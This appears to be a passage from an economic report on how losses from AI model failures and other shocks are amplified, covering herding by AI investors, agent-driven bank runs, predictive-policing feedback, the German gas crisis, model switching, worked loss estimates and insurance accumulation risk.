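The estimates come from the quarterly holdings that 10,957 American investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. They are about 0.70 for adoption, 0.60 for similarity and 0.28 for feedback, which give an r between 0.15 and 0.35. The factor is then 1.18 to 1.54, so losses in very bad times would be 18 to 54 percent larger. If adoption, similarity and feedback were each half as high and λ′ did not change, even the top value of r would fall from 0.35 to 0.04, and the amplification would almost disappear. If r doubled to 0.70,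 the factor would rise to 3.3.

Meng and Chen also tested whether similar signals or borrowing explained the pattern. If AI investors make the same mistakes in calm and in crisis, their returns should be about as spread out in both. If firms are forced to sell at different speeds, their returns should spread out more in a crisis. The spread among AI investors was 1.08 times as large in stressful periods as in calm ones, a difference that could easily be chance, while the spread among other investors was 1.41 times as large. This fits their explanation, but the data are quarterly and include few crises.

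The estimates deserve less confidence than the number of holdings suggests. The managers' reports do not state who uses AI, so Meng and Chen infer adoption from how far portfolios have become alike, which makes it hard to separate adoption from similarity. They estimate the feedback from how long prices stay away from estimated real values, and they concede that this does not establish cause. The role of λ′ is also puzzling, because in the formula r rises when trades move prices less, which is the reverse of what happens in a forced sale. The paper describes a falling λ as a loss of market depth but defines λ as the inverse of depth. The useful part of the model is its claim that a high share of AI investors isn't dangerous by itself.

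### Deposits that AI agents can move

Regulators' most recent warning about a fast loop concerns bank deposits. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports on a speech that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, prepared for an audience in Milan on 16 November. Barr warned that AI agents acting for ordinary customers, with their full permission, could speed up bank runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) adds that a run could develop in minutes if many agents noticed signs of trouble and moved money together.

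In EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr says major banks have already found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts, and the banks could not confirm that the customers had authorised them. He gives no count of these attempts, and the bank run he describes is hypothetical. He also notes that generative AI is not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

Speed alone does not raise r, the size of each round of losses relative to the one before, but it leaves less time to stop the losses. Suppose the first customers to leave take out 1 percent of a bank's deposits. If r is 0.8, the bank eventually loses 5 percent, whether each round takes a day or a minute. If r is 1.2, it loses everything after 17 rounds. Its managers and the central bank have more than two weeks to act if each round takes a day, but about a quarter of an hour if each takes a minute.

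Agents might also raise r, because a customer who would never have bothered to move money could tell an agent to find the best rate and then forget about it. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports the opposing view that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make agents unlikely to move large amounts of deposits out of banks any time soon. The danger is greater at banks with many large, uninsured depositors, who can leave quickly without AI. At Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and had arranged to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

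### Predictive policing

A feedback loop can also run through the data an AI system learns from, with no market involved. The standard example is the software American police departments used in the 2010s to decide where to patrol. Police find more crime where they look for it, so if the software learns from what patrols find, it may keep sending them back to the same places.

In 2018 Ensign and co-authors used an urn of coloured balls to model how crime records affect where a police department sends patrols. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for one district and blue for another. Every day the department draws a ball, sends its patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. When both districts have the same amount of crime, the split of patrols settles at a level that depends on the early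 records and on luck. When one has slightly more, it eventually gets nearly every patrol. This happens even if patrols find crime on 11 percent of days in that district and 10 percent in the other, for which a proportional split would be 52 to 48.

Ensign and co-authors also found that they could bring the split back to 52 to 48 by giving less weight to crimes discovered in districts that patrols already visit often. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but does not remove it.

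The mathematics is sound, but it is less certain how much the loop affected real police departments. PredPol, the company whose published method the researchers studied, said that it used reported crimes, not arrests. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, published by Brantingham and colleagues in 2018, found no significant change in the racial make-up of arrests on days when officers used the software. But two of its three authors had helped found PredPol, and comparing single days could not detect a loop that takes years to build up.

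Los Angeles stopped using the software in 2020, citing its cost, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. In 2023, The Markup, a news organisation, checked 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched a reported crime. The software's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of that year. Measuring the share of police decisions that involved the software would not have revealed the harm, which came from the way each day's records shaped the next day's patrols.

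### Estimating the feedback ratio

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide each round of losses by the one before. If firms lose €100 million in the first week after a failure, €60 million in the second and €36 million in the third, r appears to be 0.6 and the total should reach €250 million. An analyst who knows the direct and total losses can also calculate r as 1 − 1 ÷ factor, where the factor is total losses divided by direct losses. For the Japanese earthquake of 2011, the factors of 2.2 and 4.7 give r values of 0.55 and 0.79.

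Under both methods, a common shock can look like a loop. Suppose a supplier sends a faulty update to 100 firms on Monday and to 60 others on Tuesday. The losses fall from 100 to 60, as they would if r were 0.6, but no firm has harmed any other, so the true r is zero. Stopping the update after Monday would prevent Tuesday's losses, but supporting the firms that failed on Monday would not.

Financial markets have far more data than most industries, yet researchers still disagree about how large r is there. In 2012 Filimonov and Sornette estimated a form of r for E-mini futures, the fraction of price changes that were reactions to earlier price changes. They found that it rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 by 2007. A year later Hardiman and colleagues studied the same market, allowed for much slower reactions, and found a value close to 1 throughout. Filimonov and Sornette replied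 that the method itself can produce such high values, for instance by counting ordinary changes in trading activity as reactions. The size of the possible harm depends on which estimate is right, because an r of 0.7 multiplies an initial loss by 3.3 and an r of 1 puts no limit on the total.

The best evidence comes from a shock that hits some firms for reasons unrelated to their financial health, as the earthquake did. An AI outage could be studied the same way. Among firms that don't use the failed model, researchers could compare those whose suppliers use it with similar firms whose suppliers don't. If sales fall only in the first group, the loss has probably spread. The result would apply only to outages of about that length, because a longer one could exhaust the inventories and cash that kept r low.

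Data from calm periods bias the estimate in a similar way, because reserves rarely ran out then. When the plausible range for r includes 1, no single amplification factor is worth reporting. It is better to ask what would push r above 1 and how large the loss could become before no firms or money were left to affect. The estimate also needs repeating whenever firms change their AI. In Anand and colleagues' experiment with strong fundamentals, replacing one kind of agent with the other turned a complete run into no run.

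## Checking what limits or reverses the damage

A forecast that losses will multiply can be as wrong as an exposure argument. People look for substitutes and catch up later on work they postponed, and governments step in. An analyst who leaves out these reactions will overestimate the harm, as several forecasters did in Germany in 2022.

### Germany without Russian gas

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was buying more than half of its natural gas from Russia. Gas accounted for only about 1 percent of national spending, but makers of chemicals, glass and steel depended on it, and most other manufacturers depended on them. *Rapid Assessment of Economic Vulnerability using Firm-Product-Level Data* (Mueller, 2025) reports that the chemical industry's lobby claimed its plants would stop without Russian gas, causing a broad collapse in manufacturing. *The Power of Substitution*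 (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 percent of output. *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports* (Krebs, 2022) put the baseline loss at 3.2 to 8 percent.

Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists predicted a loss of only 0.5 to 3 percent. Their upper figure came from the same constant-elasticity formula as the worked example about AI. They gave gas a share of 1 percent, assumed that its supply would fall by 30 percent, and set the elasticity of substitution at 0.1. The formula gives a loss of 2.3 percent, which they rounded up to 3 percent because it leaves out the effect of people having less to spend on other things. As a check, they supposed that gas would quadruple from 1.2 to 4.8 percent of national spending. Multiplying the average of those shares by the 30 percent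 fall in supply gives a loss of about 1 percent.

Geerolf (2023), in *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a Russian gas embargo*, objected that nobody knew the elasticity well enough. In a survey of past studies, a quarter of the short-run estimates for gas were 0.05 or lower, and at 0.05 the predicted loss rises to 11.3 percent. Geerolf also argued that when gas becomes very expensive, firms that need a lot of it shut down, whereas in the formula they carry on with the same workers and less gas. Bachmann's group also ran a detailed trade model, which gave a loss of just 0.2 to 0.3 percent. *The ‘Baqaee-Farhi approach’ and a gas embargo* (2022) points out that this model lets an engineer move easily between any of 30 industries, which is unrealistic in the short run.

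The size of the shortage matters as much as the elasticity. The table applies the formula to three shortages.

| Fall in gas use | Output lost at elasticity 0.1 | Output lost at elasticity 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (roughly what happened) | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 30% (what Bachmann's group assumed) | 2.3% | 11.3% |
| 41% (all the lost Russian gas, with no replacement) | 8.1% | 25% |

Russia began cutting gas deliveries sharply in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. From July to the following March, the drop in Russian gas equaled 41 percent of Germany's usual consumption. Extra imports, mainly from Norway and by ship, replaced most of this, and consumption fell by about 20 percent while Germany put more gas than usual into storage. German output grew by 1.9 percent in 2022 as a whole, but shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

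Industry used 26 percent less gas. Production in the most energy-intensive industries fell by nearly 20 percent, but by mid-2023 other industries had declined only slightly, so the feared cascade had not happened. An important reason is that manufacturers could import gas-intensive products. BASF, the world's largest chemical company, made less ammonia in Germany and more at its plants abroad. Mueller found that 300 of about 1,600 products used 89 percent of the gas in German manufacturing. Stopping domestic production of 72 gas-intensive products that were fairly easy to import would have saved 26 percent of that gas. The direct cost would have been about €11 billion of value added, or roughly 0.3 percent of GDP.

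Moll and colleagues conclude that even a little substitution greatly reduces the economic losses from a shortage, and that future studies should focus less on cascades along supply chains and more on falling consumer demand. Their evidence counts strongly against the forecasts of collapse, but it does not prove the exposure argument right. That argument would have put the loss at 1 percent times 20 percent, or 0.2 percent of output. If the true loss was 1 percent, the amplification factor was 5. GDP also misses part of the harm, because Germans had to pay foreign suppliers much more for gas, which accounted for about 4 percent of national spending at the peak.

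### Weather, imports and subsidies

The economy's performance in 2022 doesn't directly measure the loss, because output might have grown faster if the gas had kept flowing. *Can Price Controls be Optimal?* (Krebs and Weber, 2024) estimates that the energy crisis cost Germany 4 percent of GDP within a year. That estimate covers the whole crisis, including more expensive oil and electricity, so it doesn't cleanly test either forecast about gas. It is a third as large as the most pessimistic predictions, but above the range Bachmann's group gave.

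Moll and colleagues calculate that milder weather, which many people credited, explains less than 13 percent of the gas Germany saved in 2022. Europe also had bad luck, because repairs at French nuclear reactors and a drought that reduced hydropower kept it from burning less gas in power stations.

Imports did much more to limit the damage. In a published comment on the paper, the economist James Hamilton shows that Germany's pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but its net imports fell by only about 2 billion, because it passed much less gas on to other countries. Those countries had to use less or buy elsewhere, so Germany did not have to adjust alone. Moll and colleagues rightly count this as substitution, but it depended on suppliers outside Russia still having gas to sell. A failure that hit every supplier would have left Germany much closer to the bottom row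 of the table.

Germany also had time to prepare. Moll and colleagues estimate that if Russian gas had stopped in April 2022, German storage would still have been a quarter full at the end of the winter. They assume consumption and other imports would have been the same.

Germany's energy price brake helped households without removing their reason to save gas. Suppose a family had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. The government paid the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80 percent of that past use, which is €1,040, however much gas the family then used. Each kilowatt-hour it saved still cut its bill by 25 cents. Krebs and Weber think the brake came too late and did not protect industry properly. Gutsch and Schult (2025) modeled the German economy in *The German energy crisis* and found that the brake had very little effect, and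 that payments to everybody did the most to support the economy in the short term.

Some of the damage appeared later. *The Labor Market Impact of the Energy Crisis* (Gallegos Torres and Lehr, 2026) found no job losses in the industries that used the most energy, but wages there were about 2.5 percent lower than in less exposed industries, and the effects spread to other local employers. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall* reports that by March 2026 energy-intensive production was 15.2 percent below its February 2022 level, while total industrial production was down 9.5 percent. Energy-intensive industries made up about a sixth of the total in 2015, so other industries must have shrunk by roughly 8 percent. Foreign competition and tariffs explain some of that decline, but the gap between the two groups is much narrower than it was in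 2023.

### Chile's nationwide blackout

A blackout in Chile was a real test of Summers's thought experiment about electricity. In February 2025 a transmission fault cut power to nearly the whole country for several hours. *Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026) measures the effect using records of economic transactions. Activity fell by 35 percent that day, but the country recovered half of the loss over the following days.

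The lasting loss was therefore 17.5 percent of one day's activity, or about 0.05 percent of a year's. If electricity made up 4 percent of the economy, as in Summers's example, then by the exposure argument losing all of it for a day would cost 4 percent of that day's activity. The measured loss was almost nine times that on the day and more than four times that after the recovery. Summers was right that the harm exceeds electricity's share of the economy and that activity catches up later, though his wording suggested a far more complete collapse.

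Some businesses cannot catch up. A restaurant, for example, cannot serve Tuesday's dinners a day late. Others can catch up only if their customers wait, and after a month without power, many customers would have found another supplier, moved or run out of money.

The length of an outage also changes which defences work. Sue Wing and Rose (2020) note in *Economic consequence analysis of electric power infrastructure disruptions* that stocks and extreme saving become less useful with time, while substitution and improvised methods become more useful. The most dangerous period may be when a firm has used up its stocks but has not yet found another way to work.

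### The oil price rise of the 2000s

The price of oil rose from about $30 a barrel in 2003 to more than $140 in July 2008. In a footnote to his lecture on the financial crisis, Blanchard called it ironic that the rise had done so little visible harm, when economists blamed similar increases for the deep recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s. He thought the economy had probably become less fragile in some ways and more fragile in others.

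In 2013 Blanchard and Marianna Riggi fitted a model to American data from before and after 1984 to find out why oil shocks had become less damaging. In the 1970s many wages rose automatically with prices. Higher oil prices raised wages, firms passed the cost on in higher prices, and wages rose again. By the 2000s this automatic link had almost disappeared. People also trusted the Federal Reserve to keep inflation low, so it had less need to prove its commitment by causing a slump. The same shock therefore led to smaller later rounds of effects, which amounts to a lower feedback ratio.

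Lutz Kilian gave a different explanation in 2009, arguing that the price rose mainly because the world economy was booming, and that the boom offset much of the harm. Hamilton has argued that the harm was greater than it looked, because expensive petrol cut car sales and helped push the United States into recession in late 2007. The case is good evidence that amplification can weaken over decades, but it does not show that rises in oil prices have become harmless.

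### Debts between banks

Banks owe one another enormous sums, so it seems natural that one failure should bring down many others. In 2015 Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young showed that these debts alone usually spread less loss than people assume. Owners absorb the first losses, and other banks bear only part of the rest:

most that other banks can lose = β × (outside assets − capital)

Outside assets are what a bank owns apart from claims on other banks, and β is the fraction of its debts that it owes to other banks. Suppose a bank has outside assets of 100, capital of 5 and a β of 0.2. If it lost everything, other banks would lose at most 0.2 × 95, or 19. Through these debts it could bring down three banks with capital of 5 each, but not four. To bring down even one, it would have to lose 30 percent of its assets.

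Glasserman and Young also limit the average amplification. If every bank has the same β and the same probability δ that its own losses will wipe out its capital, then

amplification factor ≤ 1 + δ ÷ (1 − β)

With a β of 0.4 and a δ of 1 percent, links between banks add less than 2 percent to expected losses. The result requires that extreme losses not be too common compared with large ones. If banks are already weak, the links can matter much more. With the same β and a δ of 30 percent, they could add up to 50 percent.

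The formulas leave out most of what went wrong in 2008, including the runs and forced sales. Glasserman and Young stress that bankruptcy costs and a loss of confidence can add much more to losses than unpaid debts do. Their reasoning carries over to unpaid bills between ordinary firms, since a supplier can lose only what a failed customer owes it. That limit doesn't apply to lost production, because a missing part worth a few cents can delay a whole car.

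### Limits that people build in

Some limits have to be in place before anything goes wrong. For each one, an analyst should find out how quickly it works and whether the fault it guards against could also disable it.

| Limit | Time to take effect | What could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | seconds to minutes | trading continues elsewhere, or traders rush to sell before the halt |
| Capital buffer | at once, if already built | one shared loss drains every bank's buffer |
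| Spare supplier | minutes if tested, months if not | it relies on the same cloud company, or has no room for more customers |
| Manual fallback | hours with trained staff, months without | staff can't reach the records they need |
| Public rescue | a weekend to several months | too many firms need help at the same time |

A trading halt gives people time to check whether a price makes sense. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash seems to have been long enough to do that. In March 2020 American exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on four separate days, but the market still fell sharply because investors had good reason to expect a recession. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and dropped it within a week. Halts had ended trading early on two of the first four days, and the authorities concluded that the rule had made investors hurry to sell before a halt.

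Capital absorbs losses immediately, but banks may be reluctant to use it. Regulators require them to hold a buffer above the strict minimum so that they can keep lending in bad times. Couaillier and colleagues at the ECB found that during the pandemic, banks with little capital above this buffer lent less than others, apparently to avoid dipping into it. An analyst who counts the whole buffer as usable will therefore expect too much lending in a crisis.

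Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, had to rely on manual work in March 2019 after attackers locked its computers. Its smelters kept running, but the division that makes aluminium parts for buildings and cars ran at about half capacity for several days. This was a good result for a company with about 35,000 employees and no working network. Some of its staff still knew how to run the machines by hand, a skill that may be less common in a firm that has used AI for years.

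### What a rescue hides

A successful rescue makes the original danger look small. Suppose a failure directly costs €10 billion and would cost a total of €50 billion if nobody intervened. The government intervenes, and the total is €15 billion. An analyst who looks only at the outcome calculates an amplification factor of 1.5 and a feedback ratio of 0.33. Without the rescue, they would have been 5 and 0.8. Nobody observes the €50 billion loss, so its size remains disputable.

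After Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, the American authorities promised by Sunday evening to protect all of its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, and did the same for Signature Bank. Protecting the uninsured depositors at the two banks cost the deposit insurance fund about $16 billion, which it charged to other banks, mostly large ones. The rescue probably prevented runs on other banks, but it gave large depositors less reason to check how safe their bank is.

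In the German gas case, the government also rescued Uniper, the country's largest gas importer. Uniper had promised gas at fixed prices to more than a hundred local utilities and had to replace its Russian supplies at many times the old cost. In June 2022 the economy minister, Robert Habeck, warned of a "Lehman effect" if such companies failed. The government took over Uniper that December and put in €13.5 billion, and Uniper lost €19 billion over the year. So the absence of a cascade in Germany reflects both substitution and the government's willingness to pay for a rescue.

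A government could also keep a bankrupt AI company's servers running by guaranteeing the company's bills. It could do much less about a fault in the company's model, because money can't correct wrong answers, and customers still wouldn't know which of their past decisions to recheck.

### How quickly firms can switch AI models

In principle, a firm can replace an AI model much faster than Germany replaced its gas. If one provider doesn't respond, software can send the request to a second within seconds. In a 2025 survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz of 100 chief information officers, 37 percent said their companies used five or more models.

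A company that uses several models may still lack a spare, because companies often use each model for a different job. Some of the officers also said that switching was becoming harder as AI took on tasks with many steps. The instructions and checks for each step suit one model, and another may follow them differently. Menlo Ventures found in mid-2025 that only 11 percent of the companies it surveyed had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same provider. This suggests that few have practised switching, but it doesn't show how many could switch in an emergency, since those that stayed may simply have been satisfied.

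Windsurf, which makes an AI code editor, had to find alternatives in June 2025 when Anthropic ended most of its direct supply of Claude with less than five days' notice. Windsurf bought some access through other companies that host Claude, offered Google's Gemini at a discount and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. The editor kept working, but its customers had less choice and more trouble. Programmers can also switch models more easily than most users, because they can test a new model's work quickly. A hospital would have to check a replacement on its own cases before using it in patient care.

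How much work a spare model saves depends on how soon staff notice the failure, how long the switch takes and how well the spare works. Suppose a help desk's AI is down for eight hours. Staff notice after 5 minutes, switching takes another 30, and the spare can handle 80 percent of the work. The desk loses all the work from the first 35 minutes and a fifth of the work from the remaining 445, or about two hours of work instead of eight. If the switch takes a day because nobody has tried it before, the outage ends before the spare is running, and the spare saves nothing.

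A planned move between cloud providers can take months. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to change provider, with up to two months' notice and normally another 30 days for the move. This right protects customers from being trapped in a bad contract, but the process is far too slow to help during an outage.

Even a well-prepared firm may find that its backup provider has no spare capacity. If all the work behind Anthropic's 40 percent share of companies' spending on language models moved to its competitors at once, they would need about 67 percent more capacity (40 ÷ 60). In June 2024, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity both had trouble on the same morning as ChatGPT, possibly because ChatGPT's users had moved to them. Testing a backup model on an ordinary day shows a firm whether the switch works, but not whether the provider will have enough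 capacity when everyone else switches too. The firm can reduce that risk by paying for reserved capacity, or by keeping a smaller model on its own computers for the most urgent work.

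## Combining the checks in one estimate

Suppose an AI model used by half of all firms works badly for four weeks. All seven inputs to this estimate are assumptions. The share of costs and the elasticity come from Acemoglu, and the other five are illustrations.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| AI's share of costs in every firm | 4.6% |
| Share of output from firms that use the model | 50% |
| Part of the model's function that is lost | 80% |
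| Length of the failure | 4 weeks of 52 |
| Elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs | 0.5 |
| Feedback ratio | 0.3 |
| Part of the loss that firms make up later | 50% |

The affected firms do all their AI work on this model and can't switch to another. Half of all output is a high share for one model, since Anthropic, the largest supplier, had about 40 percent of companies' spending on language models in late 2025.

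The direct loss is

0.046 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 4/52 ≈ 0.14 percent of annual output

which is what the economy produces in about half a day. At an elasticity of 0.5, losing 80 percent of AI's work lowers an affected firm's output by 15.5 percent, because much of its other work depends on AI. The loss is then

0.155 × 0.50 × 4/52 ≈ 0.60 percent

This figure replaces the direct loss and already includes it, so adding the two would be a mistake.

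Missed deliveries and cancelled orders then hurt other firms. With a feedback ratio of 0.3, the total is 0.60 ÷ 0.7, or 0.85 percent. This ratio is lower than the 0.55 or more implied by the Japanese earthquake because many of a firm's customers here use the same model and have already cut production, so a missing delivery harms them less.

If firms later make up half of what they lost, 0.43 percent remains, so the amplification factor is about 3. Chile recovered half of its loss after a blackout of several hours. After four weeks, more customers would have gone elsewhere, so assuming they recover half may be too optimistic.

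### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Lasting loss, % of annual output | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| Elasticity of 1 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| Elasticity of 0.3 | 1.0 | 7 |
| All affected firms switch models after one day | 0.015 | 0.1 |
| Rival models can take over some of the work | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Feedback ratio of 0.9 | 3.0 | 21 |
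| No catching up | 0.85 | 6 |

Switching changes the result by the largest factor. If every firm can move to another model after a day, the loss is 28 times smaller and the exposure argument greatly overstates the harm. If switching were instant and free, there would be no loss. But the rival models would need 80 percent more capacity to take over all the missing work. The fifth row assumes they have 25 percent to spare, which reduces the shortage from 80 to 55 percent of the failed model's normal work. The exposure argument then gives almost exactly the right answer, but only because the remaining amplification and the later catching up happen to cancel out.

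The feedback ratio adds the most percentage points to the loss, raising it from 0.43 to 3.0 percent. This assumes that losses keep spreading until they die out, even after the model is working again. If each round took a week and the spreading stopped when the model recovered, only four rounds would occur, and the lasting loss would be about 1.0 percent.

An analyst with limited time should therefore first find out whether firms can switch. If they can't, the analyst should study how losses spread next, because the difference between a ratio of 0.3 and one of 0.9 matters more than anything else in the table.

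### Adding indebted lenders

The estimate so far excludes losses from forced sales or reduced lending. An analyst adds these as a separate branch only if heavily indebted lenders are exposed to the affected firms.

Take an economy that produces €1 trillion a year, so that the lasting loss is €4.3 billion. Some affected firms fail to repay their loans, and lenders lose €1 billion. This €1 billion is not a further loss of output, because it is part of the firms' loss showing up in the lenders' accounts. What matters is how the lenders react:

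1. If they keep their leverage at 10 and raise no new capital, they have to shrink by €10 billion.
2. Other lenders take over half of that, so €5 billion of credit disappears.
3. Each euro of lost credit lowers output by 20 cents, roughly the ratio in Greenlaw and colleagues' forecast of February 2008. Output falls by a further €1 billion.

The branch adds 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 0.53 percent. If the loans had come from a pension fund with no debts, the total would have stayed at 0.43 percent. When this branch is used, the feedback ratio must leave out reduced lending, or the estimate will count the same damage twice.

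A serious AI failure could also lower the value of AI companies' debt. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the largest technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. A lender that held these bonds and had also lent to firms hurt by the failure would lose on both at once.

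### Errors in combining factors

The easiest mistake is to multiply two factors that describe the same effect. The step from 0.14 to 0.60 percent is a factor of 4.2, which covers work that stands idle because AI is missing. The factor of 10 in Elliott and Jackson's chip example covers finished goods that nobody can make because chips are missing. Both factors count the lost output that needed the missing input, so an analyst should choose one rather than multiply them and conclude that the loss is 42 times the direct one.

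Using a list of risks can lead to the same mistake. Cecchetti and colleagues list five sources of financial crises, including common exposures, links between firms and a lack of substitutes. Dependence on one AI supplier fits all three, so giving each source its own multiplier would count that dependence three times. The list is still a good way to check for omissions.

Another error is to apply a worst-case multiplier to an average loss. Suppose that out of 100 AI faults, 99 cost €10 million each and do not spread, while one costs €1 billion at first and €5 billion in total after it spreads.

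| Method | Estimated average loss per fault |
|---|---|
| Average direct loss × worst factor (19.9 × 5) | €99.5 million |
| Average direct loss × average factor (19.9 × 1.04) | €20.7 million |
| Each fault with its own factor | €59.9 million |

Only the last method is right. The worst factor applies to a single fault, so using it for all of them overstates the loss by two thirds. Using the average factor gives barely a third of the true figure, because the fault that spreads is also the one that was large to begin with.

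A single number can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. The probabilities below are again invented, and they apply only if the model has failed.

| What happens | Probability | Lasting loss, % of annual output |
|---|---|---|
| Firms switch after one day | 60% | 0.015 |
| Rivals take over some of the work | 25% | 0.15 |
| Nobody can switch, feedback ratio 0.3 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Nobody can switch, feedback ratio 0.9 | 5% | 3.0 |

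The average loss is 0.24 percent, which is 16 times the most likely loss and less than a tenth of the worst one. More than 60 percent of that average comes from the last row, which is the least understood. An honest report would give the most likely loss, the average loss and the loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, and would show how the average changes if the probability of the worst outcome is 1 or 10 percent instead of 5.

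### How insurers add up claims from one fault

Insurers have a financial reason to get this estimate right. They use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that one cause will produce many claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers could model this risk for AI. The lead author has an interest in the market growing, because he works for a company that maintains an AI standard for insurers. The 37 authors also include people from insurers, universities and AI companies.

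An accumulation model normally works in five steps:

1. The insurer records which customers depend on which AI models, cloud companies and software tools.
2. It defines an event, such as four weeks of wrong answers from one model.
3. It estimates what each dependent customer would lose.
4. It applies the terms of each policy to find out how much it would have to pay.
5. It repeats this for many events with different probabilities, and reads off the loss for a given level of rarity.

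A 1-in-250-year loss is one that an insurer has a 0.4 percent chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. If the model in the worked example fails once in 50 years on average, the 1-in-250-year loss is 0.15 percent of output, while the worst case, a loss of 3.0 percent, is a 1-in-1,000-year event. An insurer that prepared only for the 1-in-250-year loss would leave the worst case out of its planning.

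This work has hardly started for AI. Trout and colleagues report that nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents rely on the same few suppliers, the information needed for the first step. They call for full scenarios with 1-in-100-year and 1-in-250-year losses. They also note that many claims can arise together without any technical fault, since one court ruling that widened liability for AI mistakes would affect every insured firm that had made them.

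Their formula for the price of a policy is

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The others adjust it for the design of the customer's AI system, the customer's industry and the risk of simultaneous claims. Trout and colleagues offer the formula only as a sketch, and an insurer would have to avoid counting the same thing twice. If good safeguards halve the failures in tests, the probability term already reflects them. A further 25 percent discount for the same safeguards would cut the premium by 62.5 percent, although the risk had fallen by only 50 percent.

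For now, Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is low, or that insurers can manage it by limiting what they cover. They expect this to change quickly as firms depend more on the same suppliers.

### What AI exclusions change

Many insurers have started to limit their cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Several large insurers filed exclusions of their own, and regulators have approved more than 80 percent of these forms. Firms can buy separate AI cover, but only up to about $50 million. As of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in policies that do not mention AI.

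An exclusion limits the insurer's loss but not the economy's. Suppose 300 customers each lose $2 million because of a fault in the same AI model, and each has cover for $1 million. The insurer pays $300 million of the $600 million. If its policies exclude such faults, it pays nothing and the customers bear the full $600 million. Some may then be unable to pay their own suppliers, which would raise the feedback ratio. But a firm that knows it has no cover has more reason to keep a spare model.

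Such an exclusion is also hard to enforce, because the insurer has to show that the model caused the mistake and not the customer's instructions or data. Trout and colleagues note that this is often impossible without detailed records of what the AI system did.

Trout and colleagues also warn about what happens when insurers withdraw suddenly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism, and construction projects stopped because banks would not lend without cover. In 2026 dollars, they put the loss of life and property at $56 billion and the total loss at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. Yet they suggest that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of GDP over five years. If "several" means three, the total is 30 times the direct damage. Government help kept the multiplier down after 2001, and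 they present the larger figure as a worst case, but the attacks are weak evidence for a multiplier eleven times as large as the one seen in 2001.

### How insurers' scenarios compare with events

The best-known scenario of this kind is about cyberattacks in general. In October 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies imagined an attack on a major payments system that disrupted business around the world. They estimated the cost at $3.5 trillion over five years, or roughly 0.6 percent of world output in that period. This is a weighted average of three versions, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Nothing close to this has happened, and the CrowdStrike outage cost a small fraction of even the mildest version. Because the scenario is meant to describe a rare event, this doesn't refute it, but the size of the loss remains untested.

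In 2018, Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that American losses would be $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, or about $2.4 billion a day, if one of the three largest cloud companies went down for three to six days. The Amazon outage of October 2025 lasted up to 15 hours and cost American companies $0.5 to $0.65 billion, or around $0.8 to $1 billion a day. That outage started in only one of Amazon's regions, so the 2018 scenario looks reasonable, although the figure for the real outage also comes from a model.

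Insurers have also judged the probability of a rare disaster fairly well. When nuclear power was new, they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, while a government report's estimate of once in 20,000 years was far too low. The insurers had little data, but they employed engineers and inspected the plants. This is encouraging for estimates of AI risk, except that reactors, unlike AI, changed little from year to year.

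### Stress tests at central banks

Central banks use stress tests to find out whether financial firms could survive a severe but plausible shock. They use operational tests to check whether services would keep running, and financial tests to estimate how much money firms would lose and whether they could go on lending.

Most of the new work on AI is operational. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include a scenario about the most capable AI models in its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience. In October 2026 a financial industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud company, and in December the authorities planned to practise responding to several AI incidents at once. The Bank has published no loss estimates from these exercises. The only related figure is from a survey, in which 88 percent of financial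 firms expected advanced AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

British financial firms have to set an impact tolerance, the most disruption that would be acceptable, for each important service and show that they could stay within it. A tolerance measured in hours of outage misses a gradual loss of accuracy, so Shelby suggests that firms also decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as having failed.

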